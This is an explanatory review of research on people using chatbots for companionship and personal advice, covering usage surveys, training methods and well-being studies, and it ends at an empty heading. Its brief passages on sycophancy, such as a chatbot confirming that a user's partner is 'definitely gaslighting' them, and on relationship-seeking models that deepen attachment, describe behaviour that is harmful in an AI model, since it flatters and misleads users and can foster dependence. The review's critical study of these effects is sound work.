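# AI companions and personal advice from language models: risks to well-being and the responsibilities of developers

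## How do people use language models for companionship and personal advice?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone turns to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some people use a companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, which is built for an ongoing social or romantic relationship with a chatbot character. Others use a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which is built for many tasks. Both run on language models, which are computer programs that write text a piece at a time. A model's developer is the company that trains it or offers it to the public.

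What a person writes to a language model is a better guide to what they want than the type of product they use. People can ask a Replika character about a job offer or wish ChatGPT good night. Someone who types "My sister wants to borrow money again, should I say yes?" wants personal guidance, a view on what to do in their own life. Someone who opens a companion app every evening to tell a character about their day wants company, and the conversation may not contain a single question.

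People who ask a language model for advice can end up using it for company without intending to. Suppose someone asks how to talk to their sister about a loan, then returns the next evening to report how the talk went. A week later they no longer mention the loan, but they keep coming back because the whole story is already in the chat and a friend would need it explained. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) that longer coaching or counselling conversations occasionally became companionship, though the person had not come for that. The two uses also overlap. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), most of the conversations that its classifier labelled as companionship were also labelled as interpersonal advice.

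### How common is each use?

Published figures run from under half a percent to 72%. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted: messages, conversations or people.

Low estimates of how much people use language models for companionship and personal advice come from chat logs. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff and academic economists sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and used an automated classifier to label one message from each. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. But people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day.

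The 1.9% figure also leaves out a good deal of personal guidance. The classifier had separate categories for how-to advice and for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, and a question about whether to worry over a rash would probably be counted in one of those. The sample excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and deleted conversations. It therefore largely misses teenagers, as well as anything adults deleted because it was private.

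Anthropic got a similar result for Claude. It classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 as affective, meaning personal exchanges that people start because of an emotional or psychological need. These cover interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic had first removed requests to write stories and other content, as well as roleplay with fewer than four user messages, which lowers the figure slightly. On a validation set of 100 conversations, the classifier and human raters agreed on the type 84.3% of the time. The results also depend heavily on the definition used. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, including about health, careers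 and money, and found that these made up roughly 6% of sampled chats.

Surveys that count people give much higher numbers. Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults ever use a chatbot, based on a February 2026 survey. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) finds that 27% of online US adults have significant emotional or social exchanges with AI. YouGov conducted that survey in May, contacting more than 4,000 adults and then questioning a representative group of 1,000 who use AI in this way. Taken at face value, the two surveys imply that roughly half of American chatbot users have had emotional or social exchanges with AI, though the questions and samples differ. The category is also broad. The Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Přibývá lidí, kteří sdílejí s umělou inteligencí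 osobní informace*, lists entertainment and relationship advice in it alongside romantic talk and seeking contact when lonely.

The survey figure of 27% of adults and the log figure of 2% of messages are compatible because one counts people and the other counts messages. If a person sends ChatGPT fifty messages in a month and one is about a breakup, the survey counts them as a user, but that message is only 2% of what they add to the log. The survey figure is better for judging how many people a flaw in the model's advice could reach. Neither figure measures how many people rely heavily on a chatbot. Anthropic checked whether a few heavy users were driving its results and found no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category, but a random sample from a much larger pool will rarely include the same person twice, even if that person writes often.

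The highest figure comes from a nationally representative survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the US non-profit Common Sense Media, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. Common Sense Media called this "mainstream teen behavior" in its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

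That reading is too strong, because the definition shown to the teenagers named Character.AI and Replika but added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. Robb told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought the number of users was probably still large. Answers to another question in the survey support his doubt. Asked how they use or view AI companions, 46% of the teenagers picked "as a tool or program", and only 33% picked anything social. The social uses included practising conversation (18% of all respondents), getting emotional or mental health support (12%), having the chatbot as a friend or best friend (9%), and romance or flirting (8%). These smaller figures are better measures of companionship in the ordinary sense.

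A newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, questioned in March 2026. Its questions are about activities and avoid the word "companion". Among the 86% who use AI, 49% have sought its advice on decisions about their future or goals, and 37% (just under a third of all children in the age range) have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Most of this use is occasional, with 5% of young AI users discussing feelings daily. If they had a personal problem, 56% of the children would go first to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot.

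Regular users of companion apps tend to use them in moderation. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users, in which 42% logged on a few times a week, 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour.

### Who are the users, and what are they looking for?

In these surveys, age makes the biggest difference to who uses chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 ever use them, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Emotional and social use is also more common among younger adults. In the Elon survey, nearly 40% of adults under 50 reported it, while sex, race and education made little difference, according to iDNES.cz. Among children who use AI, 48% of those aged 16 and 17 have gone to it with their feelings, compared with 29% of those aged 9 to 12. Lonely children are more likely than others to do so,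 though Common Sense Media does not treat this link as cause and effect.

Estimates of how many adults and teenagers turn to chatbots out of loneliness depend on how the question is asked. Robb and Mann let teenage users choose up to three reasons from a list. The most common were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%), followed by advice (18%), constant availability (17%) and not being judged (14%). Fewer than one in ten chose feeling less lonely. In the MIT survey, 12% of regular companion users said they had started using the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. Yet nearly four in ten of the adults in the Elon survey agreed that they sometimes talk to AI to feel less lonely. It is easier to agree with an interviewer's statement than to choose it as one of your main reasons. Loneliness seems to be a common motive, but rarely the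 main one.

The Elon survey, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports in detail in *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا*, gives the fullest account of what adults get out of these conversations. Among people who use AI for social and emotional purposes, 53% ask it for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 39% sometimes tell it things they tell nobody else. Some 31% consider their chatbot a friend, and another 15% say the relationship is more complicated than that. Most (59%) would rather talk to friends or family than to the chatbot, while 11% prefer the chatbot. Nine percent engage in sexual conversation or roleplay with it.

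Half of these users also say that talking to AI makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset. However, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. Both findings are opinions, which are weak evidence of how chatbots affect people.

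Cost and access are most clearly reasons for using chatbots when people need help with their health. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health-related reasons, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). These reasons included getting health information at little or no cost (22% of all adults), getting information on something they were uncomfortable talking about (18%), and getting help deciding whether to see a doctor (15%). Upper-income adults were more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots for health (48% compared with 28%), so for many people the free chatbot is probably an addition to the doctor. For some it is the only option. Anthropic found people telling Claude that they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and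 advice to "see a therapist" is of little use to them.

### What happens inside the model

A language model takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. It adds one, then repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights. Chatterji and colleagues explain that developers usually set these in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this stage it predicts text well but is poor at conversation, since a likely continuation of a question may be another question.

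In the second stage, the developer trains the model to give answers that count as good. An important method is preference training. In a typical version, the model writes two answers to the same message and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will pick. The developer then uses the second model to rate the language model's answers, and adjusts the language model's weights each round to make highly rated answers more likely. This procedure rewards answers that people approve of, which are usually but not always good answers. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts warrant, can win approval while making answers worse. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot that hears one side of a quarrel and confirms that the user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

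In its 2025 study, Anthropic found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations, mostly over safety matters such as dangerous weight-loss plans. We cannot tell whether that rate is too low without knowing how many of the other conversations deserved an objection, since agreeing with a user is not always sycophantic.

A language model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, change with the text. They carry information from earlier words in the chat that helps the model predict the next ones, and some of that information is about the writer. For example, the message "mum says I can't go on the trip and I've got double maths tomorrow" doesn't give an age, but a schoolchild is much more likely to write it than a pensioner, and a model that picks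 up on this will predict the following words better. A user model is the information about a person that a language model encodes in its activations and uses to shape its answers. It is separate from the saved "memories" in some products, which are stored text that users can often read and delete. A user model can be wrong, and it isn't shown in the chat window.

### Measuring loneliness, dependence and well-being

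Researchers mostly study how chatbots affect people by asking users about themselves. They usually use a scale, a set of short questions whose answers are added up to give a score. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, for instance, people rate how often they have experiences such as feeling that they lack companionship. On the WHO-5 well-being index, they rate five statements about the past two weeks, such as having felt cheerful, from 0 to 5, and the total is multiplied by four to give a score out of 100. Using several questions reduces the effect of a mistake or an unusual interpretation on any one of them.

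Large surveys often have room for only one question on each topic. Common Sense Media asked children how often they feel lonely and had them rate their happiness from 0 to 10. It also asked how hard a month without AI would be, and 20% of young users and 42% of daily users answered "very" or "somewhat" hard. Common Sense Media counts this as a sign of dependency, but a child who would struggle with homework without AI gives the same answer as one who would miss a confidant.

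Emotional dependence is a narrower term for needing the chatbot for comfort so much that its absence causes distress. Questionnaires measure it with statements about missing the chatbot or feeling upset without it. Some items in the Elon survey are similar. Asked about no longer being able to discuss personal matters with AI, 24% of users said they would miss it a lot, 40% a little and 36% not at all, while 37% agreed that losing access would feel like a personal loss. Missing something a little is much milder than distress, so how common dependence appears to be is largely determined by which answers are counted as dependence.

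Developers can also measure mood from the chats. Anthropic had a model rate the tone of the user's first three and last three messages, and found that conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. These ratings cover only the user's wording within a single conversation. Anthropic notes that people tend to open with the problem, so the tone may improve simply because they have already described it.

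## Are people who use chatbots for company worse off?

On average they are. Several studies have found lower well-being or more signs of loneliness among people who use chatbots for company than among comparable people. It is much less clear that the chatbots are the cause, because people who are already unhappy or alone have more reason to start using them.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. They measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and a sense of belonging. To find out who used the app for company, they asked participants for their main reason for using it and a few words describing their relationship with the chatbots. They also analysed 4,664 chat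 sessions that 237 of the participants donated.

These methods produced very different results. Only 11.8% of participants picked companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, but 51.0% described their relationship with it using words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the people who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that counted as companionship. Some of those conversations were probably fiction, since many people use Character.AI to act out stories, and a romance in a story looks much like a romance with the chatbot.

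Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use in three ways, and each time found that it was associated with lower well-being. They used a regression, which estimates how much well-being differs with one factor while holding others constant, in this case age, gender, relationship status, time on the app and overall intensity of use. The coefficient for people who named companionship as their main reason for use was -0.48, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from -0.70 to -0.25. It was -0.32 when they identified companionship use from people's own descriptions and -0.27 when they identified it from the chats. A coefficient of -0.48 seems to mean about half a point on a scale where a typical score is a little under 5. Being single was associated with a gap of almost the same size (-0.47).

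By contrast, people who had made the chatbots a bigger part of their daily lives reported higher well-being (0.27), although this link disappeared in the analysis of the donated chats. The positive and negative associations come from the same regressions and are open to the same doubts. For example, the questionnaire on intensity of use also covers pride in using the chatbots, and people who express such pride may also describe the rest of their lives more positively.

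### Small social networks and self-disclosure

The gap between companionship users and others was wider among people who used the app intensively or were more willing to tell the chatbots personal things. This finding is less certain than the overall gap because it appears only when companionship users are defined as people who gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, so it rests on about 130 people. When Zhang and colleagues used the descriptions instead, which put half the sample in the companionship group, neither intensity nor self-disclosure significantly changed the gap.

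People who disclose a lot to chatbots might score low on well-being partly because they are in distress, which would lower their scores whether or not they confided in a chatbot. Of the conversations with a high level of self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more to it. Some psychologists would expect them to benefit most, because a chatbot could make up for the company they lack. This idea is called the social compensation hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this effect. The link between companionship use and well-being was about the same for people with small and large networks (the difference was 0.07, p = 0.51).

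People with few friends did not fare worse than others from companionship use either. In the paper's regression, the positive link between intensity of use and well-being was stronger for them than for people with many friends, although their overall well-being was much lower. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a university news article, could give the opposite impression because it links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being.

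The size of the companionship gap also depends on which factors the regression includes. When Zhang and colleagues added the size of people's networks and left out intensity, the coefficient shrank from -0.48 to -0.22. Unmeasured factors, such as a history of depression, could also change the gap.

### Self-selection and reverse causation

An invented example shows how a harmless app can look harmful. Suppose 200 people take a well-being test scored from 0 to 100. Half have just been through a breakup and average 50, while the other half average 70. Sixty of the people with a breakup start using a companion app, and so do 20 of the others. The app has no effect on anyone, but the 80 users average 55 and the 120 non-users average about 63, because most of the users have just been through a breakup.

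Suppose the app helps, raising every user's score by 4 points and bringing their average to 59. The users would still look worse off than people who never used it.

People choose how much they use chatbots, so users and non-users already differed before any use, a problem called self-selection. For example, a breakup may lead someone both to feel low and to download a companion app. Reverse causation is a related problem, in which the supposed effect is really the cause, as when feeling low itself makes someone open the app. A single survey cannot separate either explanation from harm done by the chatbot.

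Random assignment lets researchers separate a chatbot's effects from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't, because chance decides who uses it and how. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial with 981 people that detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But researchers can't easily assign someone a year-long relationship with a chatbot, so most evidence about long-term use comes from following people who chose it.

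### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom completed a second survey about 12 months later. Both surveys covered intensity of use, companionship, self-disclosure and well-being, but only the second covered how much time people spent with others in person.

Zhang and colleagues first found that people's habits lasted to a fair extent. Someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start (higher than about five people in six) was on average 0.43 standard deviations above it a year later. Intensive early use also predicted more use for companionship and more self-disclosure later, so some people who started using chatbots for entertainment may have gone on to use them for company. But 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using the chatbots, and less intensive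 users were more likely to stop.

They then asked whether early use predicted well-being a year later, after adjusting for people's well-being at the start and how much they used the chatbots at the end. They found no direct link. The coefficient for intensity was -0.03, with a p-value of 0.509, which means that a result at least this far from zero would turn up about half the time if there were no link. The coefficients for companionship and self-disclosure were just as small.

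There was, however, an indirect link through continued use. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and people who used them intensively a year later had lower well-being than we would expect from their first survey. Multiplying the coefficients for these two steps gives the indirect link, which was -0.03 for intensity and -0.02 for both companionship and self-disclosure. All three links were tiny and only narrowly significant (p-values from 0.025 to 0.048). An indirect link of -0.03 means that someone who began the year one standard deviation above average in intensity would end it 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being, or about a twentieth of a point on the scale.

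To explain the link, Zhang and colleagues tested the displacement hypothesis, which holds that people who give time and attention to a chatbot give less to other people, and feel worse for the loss of human company. In the second survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (-0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect link between intensity of use and well-being of about -0.02.

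The figures don't support the abstract's claim that the links between chatbot use and well-being were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". Taken at face value, in-person interaction accounts for less than a third of the link between intensity of use and well-being. The rest of that link (-0.06) just missed statistical significance (p = 0.074), which does not mean it is zero.

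A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured continued use, in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey, so we don't know which changed first. Between the two surveys, a woman might move to a city where she knows nobody, see fewer people, feel worse and spend her evenings on Character.AI. Her answers would fit the displacement hypothesis, even though the chatbot wasn't the reason she saw fewer people.

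The other weakness is that 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey. Zhang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey site, and about 60% of those who took the first survey were no longer active there by the time of the second, so most of the dropout probably had little to do with chatbots. But the people who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but could only account for differences they knew about. If people who were happy with their chatbots were less interested in answering another survey, the study would make long-term use look worse than it is.

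### Replika users before and after

Neither of these studies included people who don't use a companion app. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did. The researchers collected the Reddit posts of people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in a forum for Replika users. They compared each person's posts from the year before first posting in a Replika forum with those from the year after. They did the same for people who posted about general assistants such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither.

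To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often the person posted, which words they used and how much distress they already expressed. They then sorted people into bands with similar probabilities and compared people only within each band. Matching left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

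They then used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose lonely-sounding posts rise from 3% to 5% of what Replika users write, and from 2% to 3% of what the comparison group writes. The first increase is two percentage points and the second is one, so the estimated effect of Replika is one point. Subtracting the increases cancels out lasting differences between the groups, along with anything that made posts across Reddit gloomier that year.

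The method assumes that without Replika both groups would have changed by the same amount. Yuan and colleagues sensibly checked that the groups had been changing in parallel beforehand, but people often turn to a companion just when their lives change. If someone's marriage ends in March and they join a Replika forum in April, their posts will probably become lonelier with or without Replika, and matching them with people who wrote similar posts the year before won't account for the divorce.

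Lonely language increased more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups, by 0.44 to 0.58. Language suggesting suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 more, and language suggesting depression by 1.28 to 1.83 more. These figures appear to be percentage points, which would mean about one extra lonely post in every 200. Yuan and colleagues also report that loneliness was 63% to 106% higher than in the comparison groups. These figures are probably so much larger because they are relative to a low starting level.

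The posts may also not reflect people's moods accurately. Yuan and colleagues counted distressed posts with classifiers, programs trained to recognize words and phrases typical of forums about loneliness, depression or suicide. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in tests. But Replika forums are full of talk about love, comfort and being alone, so joining one may change a person's vocabulary without changing how they feel. Some of these people may also have been talking to Replika for months before their first forum post, so the date of that post does not establish when they began using it.

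### Does loneliness come first?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, addressed reverse causation more directly by surveying adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. This let them check whether changes in loneliness came before or after changes in chatbot use. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used a chatbot for social purposes, which included both seeking companionship and asking for advice on life decisions.

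Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated at the next survey. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not lead to feeling less connected.

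The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first result held on both measures. A bad week can easily skew answers to a single question. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, but a measure that barely changes in four months could miss a small effect. They call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

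Their result also changes how we should interpret the gap among Character.AI users. If lonely people seek out chatbots, part of the gap existed before they opened the app. The chatbot could still cause some of it, because people who turn to one out of loneliness may become a little lonelier and then use it more.

### When use becomes hard to control

Besides loneliness, another possible harm is problematic use, which Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) define in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* as use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. They asked 114 adults why they used AI. A year later they asked the same people how far they agreed with statements about, for example, being preoccupied with AI, losing sleep over it or hiding their use from others.

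People with stronger motives for using chatbots had higher scores for problematic use a year later, whether they wanted company, an escape from their problems, entertainment or practical help. Those who had reported any social motive scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than those who had reported none.

How people used AI seemed to matter more than how often. In a survey by Suh and colleagues, using it to manage feelings or get through difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for frequency. We should be wary of the 77%, because the survey's measures of emotional use and problematic use overlap. The first covers using AI to manage feelings, and the second counts using it to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of a problem, so some of the same behaviour raises both scores.

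Few of the participants had a serious problem. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The study may have missed some of the people at greatest risk, because 74% of those who dropped out had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed.

One result bears on whether loneliness leads to problematic use rather than the reverse. Loneliness at the start of the study had almost no correlation with problematic use more than a year later (0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while loneliness at the end was correlated with it (0.29). We would expect this pattern if problematic use made people lonelier. But a bad year could also have made both worse, and a modest correlation is easy to miss in a sample of 114.

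### Reported benefits

Many people who use chatbots for company say it helps them, including half of the emotional and social users in the Elon survey. The 18 companion users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed liked being able to talk at any hour to something that would not judge them, and several said this made it easier to think about their own feelings. One man whose partner had died chose a celebrity character whose positive way of thinking reminded him of her. Others practised difficult conversations with the chatbot before having them with a real person, such as a supervisor at work.

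Some interviewees also worried about relying too much on their companions or withdrawing from other people. In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Talayeh Aledavood of the Aalto team suggests a possible reason: a companion's support is unconditional and takes no effort to get. Over time, she suggests, users may come to find other people harder work and may stop contacting them.

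People who say a conversation comforted them are probably right, since they can tell how they felt before and after it. It is much harder for them to judge the effect of a year of such conversations, because they can't compare it with the year they would have had otherwise. The interviewees also came largely from online groups for companion users, which are unlikely to include people who tried an app and gave it up.

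A chatbot can comfort someone in the short term and still harm them in the long term. Someone who talks to Replika instead of ringing a friend may feel better that evening but have one friend fewer the following year. Small average effects, like those in the Character.AI follow-up, can also occur when some users benefit and others are harmed. The displacement hypothesis gives a reason to expect such a mix, because it predicts harm only when the chatbot replaces human company. That could apply to a student who skips dinner with her flatmates to talk to a character, but not to a housebound man who talks to one instead of watching television.

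## What happens when chatbot use is assigned at random?

The surveys of Character.AI and Replika users could not show whether chatbots make people unhappy or unhappy people seek out chatbots. A randomized trial can, but what we learn from it depends on what the comparison group does. In the trials so far, comparison groups have talked to a different chatbot, kept a diary, texted a stranger or carried on as usual, and these differences explain much of the disagreement between the results.

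### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

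The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Because people were assigned at random, this is a causal result, but it doesn't rule out small effects. Each mode had about 327 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that size will usually miss a difference of less than about 0.2 standard deviations. (A change of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 58% of it.) Adjusting for people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

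Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Although this result comes from a randomized trial, it is only a correlation, like the survey results, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The same is true of the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, were more dependent on it.

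An earlier paper on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, April 2025), reported that voice was associated with better emotional well-being than text after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. Controlling for time can undo the randomization here. Suppose that voice has no effect on mood but doubles the time everyone spends with the chatbot. A woman who would have typed for five minutes a day now talks for ten, and the adjustment compares her with someone who types for ten, who is a keener user. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice will appear to protect people from loneliness even though it has no effect. It is safer to rely on the later abstract, which reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

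The bigger limitation is that everyone in the trial had a chatbot. If four weeks of ChatGPT had made all 981 people slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, the differences between the nine groups would still have been close to zero. Over a month, it made little difference whether people typed or talked, or whether they were told to discuss personal or impersonal things. But the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without ChatGPT.

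### Heavy users on the real platform

Phang and colleagues paired the trial with an analysis of how people use ChatGPT outside a study. OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, without any human reading them. The classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

The analysis concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. Each day, the researchers added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users", whom they followed for the rest of the study. They compared this group with randomly chosen users of the same mode. The power users' conversations contained more emotional signs of every kind, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly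 neutral or practical ways.

The two groups differed less in their answers to a survey about themselves, which received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, and to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey probably missed some of the most relevant users, because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

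In a preliminary check on almost 400,000 other conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. This difference may reflect who chooses voice rather than an effect of voice itself, because people on the real platform choose between speaking and typing, and someone who wants company may well prefer to speak. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence.

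Both the trial and the platform analysis link very heavy use to signs of dependence. Neither study controlled how much people used ChatGPT, and this shared weakness is part of why they agree. The platform analysis is better evidence of how emotional use is distributed among users. If emotional use is concentrated in a small group, the average across all users could look healthy even while that group was doing badly.

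### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that behaves like a friend affects people differently from one that stays impersonal. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, or at the University of Oxford. The team needed chatbots that differed in friendliness and as little else as possible.

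The researchers used steering, which means deliberately changing a model's activations while it writes, because participants can talk a chatbot out of written instructions to be warm or formal. They trained a list of numbers, called a steering vector. When it is added to the model's activations, the model behaves as if it were seeking a relationship. It jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in them. Subtracting the vector makes the model formal and distant.

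Steering can also be applied in doses, since multiplying the vector by 0.5 before adding it halves the effect. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, with doses ranging from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (warmest). A separate test with 297 people confirmed that the model's relationship-seeking behavior increased in even steps with the dose and that its replies stayed coherent.

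In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population, talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, and to use a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

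People preferred warmer models, up to a point. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Appeal peaked at a dose of about +0.5, and attachment to the chatbot and interest in having an AI companion in future were also highest at a moderate dose. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 other models on the same behaviour and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of about +0.28. Newer models scored higher, so the industry was moving towards the dose with the strongest effects. The comparison depends on scores assigned by another language model, GPT-4.1.

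The warm models lost some of their appeal over time. In the first session they were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and slowly took to the cold ones. Yet participants grew more attached. Each week they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues called separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with warm models and rose over the month in all groups, slightly faster in the warm ones. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on.

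Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting diverging from liking. Psychologists make the same distinction in addiction, where a gambler may crave the casino long after he has stopped enjoying it. The evidence of wanting is milder here. The increase in separation distress came mainly from the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and it is normal to feel a little sad when something ends.

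The trial also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. The paper describes participants as twice as likely to do so as people who had had a single conversation, but this is based on an odds ratio of 2.02, which means roughly 44% against 28%. People weren't randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

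To see how many people were at risk, the researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot went up or down over the month. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of them, which the researchers called a signal of dependency. That label is too strong, because if both ratings had drifted at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each of the four combinations. The comparison between groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more did for every 11 people given a warm model and emotional topics instead of a cold model and politics. The evidence for the first result is not strong (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction).

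This attachment did not come with better health. Warm models improved people's mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end of the month, the difference between warm and cold models in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out any sizeable benefit or harm from warmth itself.

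The topic had a slightly larger effect than the warmth. People who had spent the month talking about their feelings and personal problems ended with worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That difference is tiny, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile, but it is the opposite of what most people would expect from a month of emotional support. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm, and that people who had them missed out on a benefit of the political ones. They base this on the group that had a single conversation, whose emotional health was about the same as the emotional group's and lower than the political group's. I would not rely on that comparison, because again chance didn't decide who was in which study, and the figures for politics contain a probable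 misprint. The estimate is given as 0.09, but its confidence interval, which should be roughly centred on the estimate, is given as 0.08 to 0.25.

### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

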